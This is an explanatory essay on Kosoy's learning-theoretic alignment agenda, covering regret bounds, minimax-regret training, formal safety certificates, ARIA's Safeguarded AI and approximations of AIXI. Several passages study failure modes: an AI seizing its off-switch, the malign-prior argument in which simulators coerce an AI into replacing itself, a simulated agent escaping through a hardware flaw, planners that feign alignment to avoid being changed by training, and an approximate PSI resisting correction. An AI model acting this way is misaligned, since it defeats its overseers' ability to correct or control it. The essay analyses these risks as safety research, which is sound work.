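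The supporters' case is strong when the problem is already stated precisely, as it was for the $\sqrt T$ bound, but weaker when the task is to find the right definition. Suppose an automated researcher proposes a formal definition of the user and proves that PSI's procedure always finds exactly one user. A computer could check every line of the proof without detecting that the definition also fits the user's cat, in which case the AI could end up serving the cat.

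## Could neural-network training stand in for the missing algorithms?

Neural-network training is already fast and works on rich problems. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy considers it plausible that deep learning, including the training of transformers, amounts to learning with a frugal universal prior, the fast and expressive prior that her agenda lacks. If so, a rigorous theory of deep learning would reveal what that prior is.

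Neural-network training meets some of the requirements almost automatically. A network that trains in a feasible time can learn only what is feasible to learn, so its implicit prior must exclude the output of secure ciphers. The prior must also be rich, because networks can model text, images and computer code. It is less clear whether networks favour simple descriptions, and nobody has proved a good regret bound for them.

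Kosoy still gives this theory low priority because many academics already work on it and a major breakthrough could make AI much more capable. She thinks alignment researchers can reasonably work on it if they are especially well placed to contribute and disciplined enough to keep dangerous results private. Funding is less scarce in this area than in hers. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, whose agenda covers the theory of training, had £5.6 million from OpenAI alone by February 2026, according to *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, a release from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

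### A claim about deep reinforcement learning

Kosoy had made a bolder claim in 2021. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who studies algorithms modelled on the human brain, had written *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety* to explain her work and where he disagreed. He doubted that powerful AI would resemble a Bayesian agent, and pointed to deep Q-learning as a method that doesn't resemble one. Q-learning estimates the total reward that will follow each action in each state, and corrects its estimates after every step. Deep Q-learning stores the estimates in a neural network instead of a table.

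Kosoy answered that a Bayesian regret bound is a standard for judging an algorithm's performance and implies nothing about how the algorithm works inside. She wrote that ordinary Q-learning meets such a standard, but that she can't prove much about deep Q-learning because researchers understand deep learning so poorly. In the discussion below the post, she claimed that any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm has a Bayesian regret per step that vanishes as the discount factor approaches 1, for some natural prior. She said this is true of deep reinforcement learning too, although nobody can yet describe the prior or how fast the regret shrinks.

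The claim has content only once someone describes the prior and explains why it is "natural", because almost any algorithm, however bad, has zero regret under some prior. For example, a greenhouse controller that never waters has zero regret under a prior that is certain the soil never dries. The claim also gives no rate, which matters because if the average loss fell as $1/\ln T$ over $T$ steps, it would tend to zero but take about $10^{43}$ steps to reach 0.01.

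Kosoy mentioned a result that might help describe the prior. Allen-Zhu and colleagues had shown that a three-layer network can learn anything that a similar network with sufficiently smooth units can express. But their learner works from a fixed set of data, so it doesn't have to explore, and today's networks have many more than three layers. AISI also notes that training runs with identical architectures can end in qualitatively different solutions, with some networks memorising their data and others generalising. A description of the prior would have to account for both outcomes.

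Even if some version of the claim is true, it might be of little use for safety, because Bayesian regret is only an average over the prior. A prior that engineers infer from a network's successes will probably give most weight to environments like those the network trained on.

### Byrnes's doubts

Byrnes thinks that learners with provable regret bounds will turn out to be too weak. A program that only adjusts the weights on a list of hypotheses might well be safe, because nothing in it is trying to do anything, but he expects it to stop improving far below human level. To invent new concepts, he argues, an AI has to choose which thoughts to pursue and learn from experience which ones are useful. He calls this "RL-on-thoughts" and believes the human brain does it.

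Byrnes's example is an AI that assists an inventor of microscopes. It might notice a link between lenses and an abstract branch of geometry, decide to study the geometry first, and look for a textbook. An AI that sets itself goals like these could also work out that it will learn more if nobody can switch it off. Byrnes therefore expects the danger to arise while the AI is building its picture of the world, before anyone uses that picture to make decisions. He thinks that a proof of a regret bound for such an AI, if one is possible at all, would have to deal explicitly with problems such as the AI seizing its own off-switch.

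Kosoy usually bypasses these problems by arguing that seizing the off-switch would lead to a bad score, so an algorithm with a proved limit on its regret won't do it. Byrnes found this argument suspiciously easy. Kosoy replied that cryptographers don't list every possible attack on a cipher either, since their proofs cover all attacks that fit the assumptions. She agreed that a capable AI needs to learn which thoughts to pursue, and said she was trying to formalise this with the agents that run programs and learn from the output. She also said that her framework does account for inner misalignment, as malign hypotheses in the prior.

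In an exchange with Byrnes, Kosoy took brains and deep learning as evidence that the algorithms she wants exist. No algorithm can learn everything, so brains and deep learning must be good at learning some space of hypotheses. Because they are so general, she thinks that space probably has a simple description. Byrnes pointed out that nobody has a performance guarantee for a brain or for AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. Kosoy agreed, and said that the purpose of research is to get things we don't yet have.

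Her argument is better evidence that a hypothesis space exists than that it has a simple description. Evolution and engineers have both produced learners by trial and error, and such a learner could be good at a long, irregular list of things. Byrnes's argument also has a gap. He gives reasons to think that a proof would have to refer to the AI's goals, but a theorem can rule out a whole class of failures without naming them, as proofs in cryptography do.

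### Hard problems that networks solve anyway

Hardness results make the success of networks look surprising. Suppose that an action is a point $a$ on the unit sphere in 50 dimensions, and that a hidden point $\theta$ on the sphere determines the reward:

$$r(a)=\max(0,\;\theta\cdot a-0.9)$$

A network with a single unit can compute this function. The best action is $\theta$ itself, which gives a reward of 0.1, but every action more than about 26 degrees from $\theta$ gives zero. A random guess lands close enough less than once in $10^{18}$ tries, and until one does, the learner gets only zero rewards. No learner can do much better than guessing, however fast its computer.

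Practical problems usually give more away. Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, set out to explain why networks often do well even though they explore at random. They show that in many MDPs, a planner can find a good policy by starting from the results of random behaviour and looking only a few steps ahead. Let $Q_0(s,a)$ be the average total reward of an agent that takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then acts at random. Each further step of lookahead applies the rule

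$$Q_{k+1}(s,a)=r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\max_{a'}Q_k(s',a')$$

where $P$ gives the probabilities of the next state $s'$. If two or three rounds of this are enough to pick out the best action, the learner doesn't need a clever way to explore. It can watch what happens after random moves and let a network estimate the averages.

This would work at a password terminal that rewarded every correct digit, but not at the silent one. There, a random typist who gets the first of 40 digits right will open the terminal on that attempt with probability $2^{-39}$, while one who gets it wrong has no chance. The correct first digit therefore has a higher average reward, but a learner would need, on average, about 550 billion attempts starting with that digit to see the terminal open once.

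This explains why networks succeed on problems that need little lookahead. It could support a guarantee only if a designer knew in advance that a new problem was of this kind, and nobody can test that without already understanding the environment. The AI that Kosoy wants would have to defend people over long periods against a capable adversary. Its plans, like the silent terminal, may pay off only after a long series of correct moves, so success at video games is weak evidence that training would find them.

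### What theory proves about networks of realistic size

The simplest guarantee for a learner counts its hypotheses. As Sham Kakade explained in the lecture *Towards a Theory of Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a learner that picks from a finite class $F$ comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best member after a number of samples on the order of

$$\frac{\log|F|}{\varepsilon^2}$$

An image classifier with 25 million weights of 16 bits each has $2^{400{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, and ignoring constants, the formula requires about 110 billion examples. Engineers routinely train networks of this size on about a million examples. The bound is loose because it counts every possible setting of the weights, including those that training would never reach. Kakade's lecture lists deep learning as a case in which the training algorithm also determines how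 complex the learner effectively is.

Reinforcement learning adds the difficulty that a learner sees only the results of its own actions. Theorists have found many guarantees whose data requirements grow with $\log|F|$, but *An Incomplete Theory for RL* notes that much of this work relies on some kind of linear structure in the problem. Large networks are far from linear, and they have no comparable general bound.

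Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many different weight settings produce the same behaviour, tries to measure a network's effective complexity directly. Its central quantity, the local learning coefficient $\lambda$, describes how quickly the volume of acceptable settings near a solution shrinks as the limit on extra loss is tightened. Allowing only a tenth as much extra loss shrinks that volume by a factor of about $10^\lambda$. A solution with a small $\lambda$ counts as simple because a relatively large volume of nearby settings performs almost as well.

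*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends this theory to deep reinforcement learning. It proves that $\lambda$ governs how a Bayesian learner's beliefs concentrate on particular policies as data come in. In simplified form, the learner prefers the policy with the lowest value of

$$n\,R+\lambda\ln n$$

where $n$ is the number of trajectories (complete runs) it has seen and $R$ is the policy's regret per trajectory. Suppose a crude policy has a regret of 0.05 and $\lambda=2$, while a perfect policy has no regret and $\lambda=20$. After 1,000 trajectories the crude policy scores about 64 and the perfect one 138, so the learner prefers the crude one. After 10,000 the scores are about 518 and 184, and it prefers the perfect one. The switch comes at about 2,900 trajectories. In experiments in a gridworld, a simple environment of squares on a board,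 regret did fall in sudden steps while the estimate of $\lambda$ rose in sudden steps.

This lends some support to Kosoy's suggestion, because it gives deep reinforcement learning a measurable preference for simplicity. But $\lambda$ measures the geometry of the weights, which is different from the length of a description in some language. The theorem also concerns an ideal Bayesian learner, while engineers train networks by making small adjustments to the weights. How closely the two correspond is an open problem. Even for the ideal learner, the formula only determines which policy the learner favors after a given amount of data, and does not limit that policy's regret in a new environment.

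AISI's agenda lists several gaps in the theory of neural-network training: why some batch sizes and learning rates work better than others, what role the random choice of training examples plays, and why standard tricks for keeping a network's internal signals in range are so effective. AISI wants either a theory of these things or reasonable assurance that they don't matter. It also warns that training an AI continually on the situations it meets gives only an average-case regret bound, so single errors can still occur. A system that makes one serious error per million decisions would make about ten a day if it made ten million decisions a day.

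AISI knows of no earlier work on Kosoy's central problem, which is to find a frugal prior with guarantees for agents that can run on the largest available computers. But some parts of the theory are already useful in ordinary training.

### Training against the worst environment

Engineers often train a network to maximise its average reward across many randomly varied environments. Suppose they train a greenhouse controller that sees the soil through a camera. In 999 of every 1,000 simulated greenhouses, soil looks dark only when it is moist. In the remaining one, the soil is peat, which looks dark even when it is dry. A controller that learns to keep the soil dark instead of moist loses up to 1 unit of reward per hour on peat, but at most 0.001 on average. If training stops once the average is within 0.01 of the best possible, it may well stop at this controller. Researchers call this goal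 misgeneralisation, because the network learned a goal that matched the intended one in training but not elsewhere.

One alternative is to minimise the largest regret over all the environments:

$$\min_\pi\;\max_\theta\;\big[V^*_\theta-V_\theta(\pi)\big]$$

where $V_\theta(\pi)$ is the expected reward of policy $\pi$ in environment $\theta$ and $V^*_\theta$ is the best possible. The controller that keeps the soil dark has a regret of 1 by this measure, however rare peat is. If some other controller does well in every greenhouse, training that comes within 0.01 of the optimum has to reject it.

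This is Savage's minimax regret rule, which differs from the infra-Bayesian rule. Suppose the simulator sometimes produces a greenhouse with a broken pump, where every policy earns nothing. The worst-case reward is then zero for every policy, so an agent that applied maximin to the whole set of greenhouses would have no reason to prefer one policy to another. Regret in the broken greenhouse is also zero for every policy, so that greenhouse doesn't affect the choice of policy under Savage's rule, and the controller still has to learn about peat.

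*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves more generally that goal misgeneralisation is possible when training approximately maximises average reward, but not when it approximately minimises worst-case regret. In the accompanying experiments, networks trained on randomly varied grid worlds misgeneralised. Other networks were trained with a second program that looked for environments where their regret was high and gave them more of those to practise on. These networks were more robust, but they did not always find the minimax-regret policy.

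The theorem therefore gives a guarantee about any policy close to the optimum, but it is hard to tell whether a particular network is close. Regret compares a policy with the best possible one, which the engineers don't have, so the training program has to estimate regret. The search also covers only environments that the simulator can produce, so the objective offers no protection on peat if the simulator never produces it.

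### Proving something about the finished policy

Another option is to train a network as usual and then prove that it has a given property. Proposals for "guaranteed safe AI", including one by David Dalrymple (known as davidad) and colleagues in 2024, combine a formal model of the world, a specification of acceptable behaviour, and a proof that the system meets the specification in the model. The proof is often a certificate, a mathematical object that is hard to find but easy to check.

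Suppose a neural network runs the pumps of a water tank. After a surge, the water is 1 cm above its normal level, and the tank overflows at 10 cm. In the model, as long as the network is in control, the level rises by 1 cm each minute with probability 0.2 and falls by 1 cm with probability 0.8. The certificate is the function $V(k)=4^k$, where $k$ is the height above normal. Its average stays constant from one minute to the next:

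$$0.2\cdot4^{k+1}+0.8\cdot4^{k-1}=4^k$$

The function $V$ starts at 4 and would reach $4^{10}$ if the tank overflowed. Since its average can't grow, the probability of an overflow before the water returns to its normal level is at most $4/4^{10}$, or 1 in 262,144. A program can check the certificate with nine small calculations, one for each level from 1 to 9, and the result covers every possible sequence of rises and falls. A certificate can also cover a credal set. This one remains valid if the model specifies only that a rise has a probability of at most 0.2, since a smaller probability makes the average of $V$ fall.

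For a realistic controller, a second neural network can learn a function to serve as $V$, and a small trusted program can check it. In *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan for a programme at ARIA, one of CORAL's funders, Nora Ammann calls these neural certificates a promising approach for systems where finding a proof by hand is hopeless. Checking them can take a lot of computation. A checker that divides each of 6 variables into 10 ranges must cover a million cases, and with 20 variables it must cover $10^{20}$. Better checkers divide the space more finely only where they need to, but the number of variables is still an obstacle.

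A certificate is in some ways stronger than a regret bound because it holds for the actual network from its first action, regardless of how engineers trained it. But it covers only the specified property in the specified model. The tank's controller could waste any amount of electricity without breaking its guarantee. If a pump wears out and the level starts to rise half the time, the certificate no longer holds for the tank, even though it still holds for the model. If the network keeps learning, someone has to check it again after each change.

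ARIA's £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, set out to demonstrate guarantees of this kind in settings such as energy grids. Under ARIA's original plan, one strand would use the most advanced AI to help experts build mathematical models and train autonomous systems that others could verify. The programme would also build a "gatekeeper", an AI system to understand and reduce the risks from other AI agents.

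That plan has changed a lot. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains why he stopped funding the machine-learning strand just before applications closed. The last four or five leading AI models had all exceeded his expectations, so he expected many of the capabilities the strand was meant to develop to arrive soon anyway. Ammann, who has since replaced him as director, writes that ARIA moved the strand's £18 million into tools for mathematical modelling and proof, and that an international agreement to use gatekeepers has become less likely.

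ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page reports that the agency also cancelled a planned second round of funding for physical applications, although the first-round projects will run to completion. The focus is now on cybersecurity, and a call for teams to build and attack verified security software was open until 1 July 2026. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for systems such as power grids. The verified operating-system kernel seL4 is a good precedent, since it withstood sustained attacks by testers, even on a manned helicopter. But seL4 is a hand-written program, which is much easier to reason about than a trained network.

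The plan still includes neural controllers as a later goal. Ammann describes systems that have a joint certificate for a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, so that the backup can take over if the monitor detects a problem. She also wants a modelling language that can express Knightian uncertainty, much like Kosoy's credal sets, and build large models by connecting smaller ones in diagrams, much like Kosoy's string machines. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

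A certificate for Kosoy's defensive AI would require a specification of harm and a formal model that includes people and hostile AI systems. Ammann's example of a specification limits how much more likely the system can make a harmful outcome than if it had done nothing. Someone still has to define a harmful outcome, and in PSI the AI would have to infer that definition from its user.

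## Which failures return when the exact algorithm is approximated?

If an algorithm with a proven guarantee takes too much computation to run, there are three ways to reduce the computation, and each affects the guarantee differently. Stopping a calculation early or rounding it introduces a numerical error, which often adds a term to the bound. Shrinking the hypothesis class until the exact calculation is fast keeps the guarantee, but only for environments in the smaller class. Replacing part of the algorithm with a heuristic or a trained network leaves no bound unless someone proves a new one.

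### How far a numerical error travels

The robust bandit learner is a mild case, because its solver's imprecision adds at most 1 to the regret over the whole run. Errors in a model of the world cost more, since they build up along a plan. Suppose the model never gets the probability of any next event wrong by more than $\delta$, and rewards are between 0 and 1. The estimated value of an $m$-step plan is then off by at most

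$$\delta\,\frac{m(m+1)}{2}$$

With $\delta=0.001$, the error is at most 0.055 out of a possible 10 for a ten-step plan and about 500 out of a possible 1,000 for a 1,000-step plan.

This calculation needs the model to be accurate for every action the planner considers, but a model usually learns from data that an earlier policy collected. If that policy took an action once in a thousand steps, the model can be off by 0.1 for that action while its average error over the data is only 0.0001. A planner looks for the highest predicted reward, so it tends to pick actions whose reward the model overestimates. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026), which studies what follows once an agent has a good approximation to a universal predictor, therefore makes explicit assumptions about planning and about coverage (whether the data include the actions that matter). It also notes that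 training a model on whole transcripts, with actions and responses together, doesn't by itself establish the accuracy its guarantees require.

An approximate planner's error can be small on average over a simplicity prior and still be total in one environment, as with Bayesian regret. The average error would have to be below $2^{-100}$ to guarantee anything about a 100-bit environment. The bandit solver could reach that precision with little extra computation per binary digit. A planner that estimates values from random simulations needs four times as many simulations to halve its error, so 100 more binary digits would take $2^{200}$ times as many.

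### The Monte Carlo version of AIXI

Researchers have been approximating AIXI for longer than anything in Kosoy's agenda. Hutter's own computable version, AIXI*tl*, runs every program shorter than $l$ bits for at most $t$ steps before each action, then follows the program with the best provable value. With $l=100$, it would have to run about $10^{30}$ programs before each action.

Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, replaced the class of all programs with prediction suffix trees. Each tree predicts the next bit from the last few bits, using more of them only where that helps. For instance, a tree might predict a 1 with probability 0.9 if the last bit was 1, but also use the bit before it if the last bit was 0. There are 458,330 tree shapes of depth five or less, and the experiments used depths of 32 to 96. Context-tree weighting still calculates the exact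 weighted average over all trees up to the chosen depth, because it updates only one node per level for each new bit. The prior still favours simple trees, as AIXI's favours short programs.

If $w_\rho$ is the prior weight of a model $\rho$, and $D_n(\rho)$ measures how much worse than the true environment $\rho$ predicts over $n$ steps, the mixture's total squared prediction error is at most

$$\min_{\rho}\big[-\ln w_\rho + D_n(\rho)\big]$$

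Suppose the class contains a perfect model with weight $2^{-100}$. The agent's total error is then at most about 69, however long it runs. If the best model in the class instead falls short by 0.01 per step, the bound on total error is about 10,000 after a million steps, and the bound per step approaches 0.01. The theorem still holds, but it no longer guarantees that the agent will learn to predict its world.

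The program plans by simulating several hundred or several thousand possible futures, concentrating on the promising ones. Veness and colleagues report near-optimal play on eight small problems, including mazes, noughts and crosses against a random opponent, and a three-card version of poker. The search took 0.1 seconds per move on some problems and 12.6 seconds on one. They also tried a version of Pacman with about $10^{60}$ states, in which the player sees only nearby walls and hints of food and ghosts. The program learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill. Veness and colleagues didn't expect it to cope with real images or sound, which would need trees too large to learn.

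AIXI explores when the information is worth the reward it gives up, which it can judge only by planning over its whole life. That calculation is intractable, so the program plans 2 to 12 steps ahead and, as a heuristic, sometimes acts at random. Veness and colleagues prove that a planner with a long enough horizon approaches the best average reward in the environments their trees can describe, provided that no mistake is permanent. The proof doesn't cover the program they ran, because its horizon is short, and they say that their argument linking the two isn't completely rigorous.

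*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) describes an agent that predicts future reward directly, as most practical reinforcement learners do, without modelling the environment. According to the paper, it is the first agent of this type proven to eventually come within a chosen margin $\varepsilon$ of the best behaviour in general environments. But it still relies on universal induction for its predictions, which no computer can carry out exactly.

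### When the true environment is missing

AIXI avoids having the true environment missing from its hypothesis class by including every computable environment, although Kosoy points out that this leaves out worlds containing other AIXIs. An infra-Bayesian agent avoids the same problem by including hypotheses that leave part of the world unspecified. Shrinking the class weakens both protections and can cause errors even in parts of the world that the class describes.

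In the AXRP interview, Kosoy gives the example of a bit stream whose even-numbered bits follow a rule while the odd ones do something that no hypothesis captures. Suppose that 60% of the even bits are 0 and 90% of the odd bits are 1. One hypothesis gives the correct probabilities for the even bits and treats the odd bits as fair coin tosses. The other gives the correct probabilities for the odd bits and treats the even bits as fair. Because the odd bits are much further from fair, they provide most of the evidence, and after 20 pairs the second hypothesis is typically about a thousand times as likely as the first. A Bayesian then treats the even bits as coin tosses and gives up the profit from betting on them.

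The infra-Bayesian remedy is a hypothesis that gives the 60% rule and leaves the odd bits unspecified. But the fast algorithms only work with hypotheses of a particular form, such as linear equations on a ball, and a vague hypothesis that is true may not have that form.

Simplicity priors may offer some protection of their own. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* cites Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, who showed that a version of Solomonoff induction learns to predict a deterministic, computable part of a sequence even if the whole sequence is uncomputable. If every even bit is 0, this predictor eventually gets the even bits right whatever the odd bits are. Kosoy lists as open problems whether this result extends to random subsequences and whether it holds for a version of the prior with bounded memory. Until someone solves the second problem, nobody knows whether an approximation to the exact predictor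 is robust in the same way.

A large class isn't sufficient either. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that some choices of universal prior prevent AIXI from ever converging to optimal behaviour. An approximation changes the prior's weights as well as the class, so its designer has to check both.

### When exploration is a heuristic

The exact designs deal with traps by assuming that none exist or by relying on an adviser who never enters one. Random exploration removes both protections. One of Veness and colleagues' test problems has a tiger behind one of two doors and gold behind the other. Opening the tiger's door loses 100 points, finding the gold earns 10, and listening loses 1 and indicates the right door 85% of the time. The program began by making 99% of its moves at random and reduced that share by 0.01% of its current value with each move. It played almost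 optimally after 25,000 moves, about 9,000 of them random. A third of random moves open the tiger's door, so it opened that door at random about 3,000 times.

This was possible in the experiment because the game continued after every encounter, and Veness and colleagues measured performance with exploration switched off. If encounters with the tiger had been fatal, the agent would have had less than a 2% chance of surviving ten random moves.

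Kosoy's proposal in which an AI learns from a person's estimates of their own chances tolerates some error in the AI's model of the person. The AI also learns to imitate the person. When it takes over for an hour, it draws a few samples of what the person might do and picks the one it expects the person to be happiest with later. If the person has at most a 1% chance of making a fatal mistake in that hour, and the AI chooses among five samples, the AI's chance is at most 5%. If its model of the person is wrong by up to 2 percentage points, that limit rises to 15%. With a thousand samples there is no guarantee, because the same calculation gives a number far above 100%. The AI can be more capable than the person only by choosing among more samples, so the same error in the model adds more risk as the AI becomes more capable. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much better the AI's choices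 are than the person's.

### Hypotheses that contain an adversary

A learner with a rich prior may fail even if nobody approximates it. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made the argument that *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* expounds, and Kosoy told AXRP that it sounds absurd but becomes more convincing the more she thinks about it. It runs as follows:

1. AIXI needs a hypothesis that predicts its own inputs. The laws of physics aren't enough, because the hypothesis must also contain a bridge rule, which turns the positions of particles into, say, the pixels of one particular camera. That rule is very long.
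2. Another universe with simple laws might contain intelligent beings who want to influence ours. They could simulate the AI's history and write its inputs somewhere that is easy to specify, such as the spins of a row of electrons.
3. "Read those spins" is a short bridge rule. If it makes the whole hypothesis 100 bits shorter, the AI considers it $2^{100}$ times as likely as ordinary physics.
4. The simulators supply correct predictions until a moment that matters to them. Then they predict a disaster unless the AI replaces itself with a program of their choosing.

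The prediction will prove false, but only after the AI has replaced itself. A threat about what would happen if the AI disobeyed is even harder to refute, because an AI that obeys never tests it. An AI that only makes forecasts isn't safe either, since the simulators can choose a forecast whose publication has irreversible effects.

In PSI, hypotheses describe the universe from outside, so the long bridge rule disappears. If the Physicalist Agreement Conjecture holds, the AI also won't believe in simulators its user doesn't believe in. A trained network that predicts its own inputs brings the bridge rule back. Kosoy thinks some agents might discover physicalist hypotheses for themselves. To do this, an agent must refer to its own source code, which AIXI can't do because its code is infinitely long. An agent that can run programs might have a short version of itself to refer to, though Kosoy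 said she and Appel were still a little confused about this.

A smaller hypothesis class can help here, unlike in the other cases. No suffix tree of depth 96 or set of linear equations on a ball contains a civilisation. The danger returns when the class is rich enough to describe a world with people in it, and a defensive AI would need a class that rich. Penalising running time gives partial protection. If a prior divides each program's weight by its running time, and the simulators' program takes $2^{60}$ times as long as the honest one, their advantage shrinks from 100 bits to 40, which still favours them by a factor of about a trillion.

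Critics doubt that simulators could manage this. The argument requires the simulators to understand the AI's prior well enough to steer it, using less computing power than it takes to use the prior. In the discussion in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, one participant answers that such differences in computing power are common, since algorithms for the same problem often differ greatly in efficiency. For example, people who can't run a perfect chess program can still predict that it will beat a beginner. But steering an AI requires much more precise predictions, and simulators with finite computers would also have to approximate the prior.

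*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* discusses another objection. If a prior that reasons properly takes simulators seriously, people should too, so there is no attack. Its author used to hold this view and has partly abandoned it. The objection works if the AI and its user have the same reasons to take simulators seriously. Under the usual priors they don't, because simulators have more reason to target a powerful AI than an ordinary person.

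An agent that learns by running programs faces a related danger if it dogmatically believes that running them has no side effects. It might simulate a hostile agent, which could escape through a hardware flaw. Kosoy suggests randomly varying the code each time, which would make a precise exploit harder. She has also suggested homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without decrypting it, but it is extremely slow. A faster substitute would give up that protection where the simulated programs are most capable.

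### Why a search can find an agent with its own goal

Unlike a learner that adjusts the weights on a short list of MDPs, a search over programs or network weights can produce a kind of hypothesis that its designers never listed, because it keeps whatever scores well. Suppose a task involves a million situations, each with two possible responses. A table of the right responses takes a million bits. A general planner might take 10,000 bits and a description of a goal another 100, and together they could produce the same responses. A search that favors short programs will therefore select the planner, which pursues a goal.

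The search has much weaker grounds for choosing the right goal. If the intended goal takes 120 bits to specify and a cruder one takes 100, and both lead to the same behaviour throughout training, a simplicity prior favours the cruder goal by a factor of about a million. More training of the same kind doesn't help, because both goals get the same score. A planner with an unrelated goal may also get that score if it behaves well because it has worked out that training would otherwise change it. The usual precedent is evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants, though many of them use contraceptives.

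Network training also selects among many weight settings that fit the data equally well, though it doesn't measure program length. Christiano argues in *Better priors as a safety problem* that fitting a neural network implicitly uses a "wrong" prior, which makes the network need more data and generalise in ways that people wouldn't endorse. He considers the objection that this is harmless if aligned and unaligned AIs both use networks, since both would have the same handicap, but concludes that it is still an alignment problem.

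In the exact design, a regret bound for every hypothesis in the class rules this failure out, as long as the true environment is in the class. A policy that kept pursuing the cruder goal would keep losing reward where the two goals diverged, which would break the bound. But the bound still permits a limited total loss, and in an environment with traps, one fatal action may be enough to achieve the wrong goal. A trained substitute has no such bound. Kosoy argues in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that PSI is the only protocol she knows of with an account of how to prevent inner misalignment robustly. But that account concerns the AI's initial beliefs and how they change, and a network trained to imitate PSI might not have those beliefs.

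The 2025 grid-world experiments described earlier show the failure in real networks. Those networks are small, run in toy worlds, and don't approximate any algorithm with a guarantee, so the experiments give little evidence about how an approximation to PSI would behave.

The theorem that accompanies the experiments applies beyond them, to any method that only approximately maximises average reward. It would therefore cover a future algorithm from Kosoy's agenda if that algorithm's guarantee were Bayesian. A small regret bound in each environment would rule out the wrong goal, so that kind of guarantee is more useful once engineers start to approximate.

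### The wrong user or the wrong goal

A numerical error near PSI's threshold for agency can change its choice of user. Using a smaller hypothesis class causes a different problem. An infra-Bayesian agent keeps its hypotheses simple by leaving people's behaviour unspecified, as in the example of the household robot. But PSI needs a hypothesis under which the universe runs one particular program, the user. If a hypothesis lets the person do anything, the universe needn't be running any such program, and the protocol would discard the hypothesis for having no user. The hypotheses would therefore have to describe the user in detail, and the user is the most complicated thing in the environment. Kosoy has not said how a frugal prior would manage this.

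Engineers might train a network to recognise the user instead. Kosoy asks what such an AI would learn if it received signals from sensors on a person's muscles. It might learn to refer to the muscles or to the sensors, and the training data would fit both. The difference would appear only if someone else wore the sensors or the AI found a way to produce the signals itself.

Goals have the same difficulty. PSI defines the user's goals over what the universe computes, while almost every practical learner uses rewards that depend on what it observes. Averaging over the universes the agent considers can convert such a goal into a reward over observations, but this loses the guarantee. Suppose an agent should reduce malaria and sees only reports from clinics. The reports are accurate in 99% of the universes it considers, and in the rest the clinics have closed and report no cases. Because a low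 count usually means little malaria, the converted reward for a low count is high. In a universe where the clinics have closed, the agent receives this high reward while malaria spreads. A regret bound for the converted reward still holds there, but it doesn't limit how much malaria spreads.

Critics also question whether there is a goal to find, since people are inconsistent. Kosoy accepts that describing a person with a utility function is only an approximation. She compares it to the sun's centre of mass, which astronomers use even though it isn't exactly defined, because nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the sun. She adds that calling an AI "aligned" or "safe" already presupposes that people have more or less definite values. If a person turns out to be better described as several agents, or as one whose preferences change over time, she would extend the theory, but only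 after the simple model is well understood. This is a reasonable order for research, but it leaves open how badly an AI built on the simple model would serve an inconsistent person.

A misreading would be hard to repair once the AI was running. Many alignment researchers want AI systems to be corrigible, meaning that they let people correct them or switch them off. PSI isn't designed for this. Kosoy considers corrigibility an unnatural concept that is hard to formalise, though she thinks weaker forms may be feasible, such as requiring that the AI not make failure more likely than it would be without its help. An exact PSI with the right user would need little correction, but an approximate one could settle on the wrong person or goal and would then resist changes that interfered with that goal.

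### Poorly understood aspects of agency

Kosoy's general argument for a complete theory also applies to approximations. She writes in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that if people don't understand some aspect of agency, an AI without it is probably too weak to protect humanity, and an AI with it is probably unaligned. Alignment is a small target, and designers are likely to miss it if they haven't accounted for a significant effect.

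The argument doesn't apply to a greenhouse controller, which can lack most aspects of agency and still do its job. For a defensive AI, the argument's strength depends on how often an unexplained aspect affects the AI's goals, since some may affect only its speed. The risk grows with the number of unexplained aspects. If there were ten, each with an independent 80% chance of being harmless, the chance that all were harmless would be 11%. Nobody has a way to estimate the actual probability for each aspect, so the "probably" in Kosoy's argument is her judgement rather than a derived result.

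Whether her argument also counts against the loosely based implementations she allows depends on which part of the algorithm engineers replace. If a network proposes plans and a small trusted program checks each one against the exact model before the AI acts, nobody needs to understand how the network finds them. Bad plans fail the check, so at worst the AI does less than it could.

Replacing the prior with a network is different, because nobody would understand how the AI learned what the world is like, which is a central aspect of agency. A checker would be of little use, since it would test plans against a model from the same network, and the plans would pass even if that model contained a simulator or the wrong user. If transformers do learn with something like a frugal universal prior, engineers who had a finished theory of every other part would be tempted to use a transformer as the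 prior. By her own argument, the result would probably be unaligned unless someone first explained what the network had learned to assume.

Her reply to Byrnes, that a regret bound implies nothing about how an algorithm works inside, suggests a weaker reading of "understand", in which designers understand a trained component well enough if they have a proved limit on the harm it can do, even if they don't know how it works. An implementation loosely based on the exact algorithm would then be acceptable wherever such a limit exists, and the objection to it would apply only to the parts without one.
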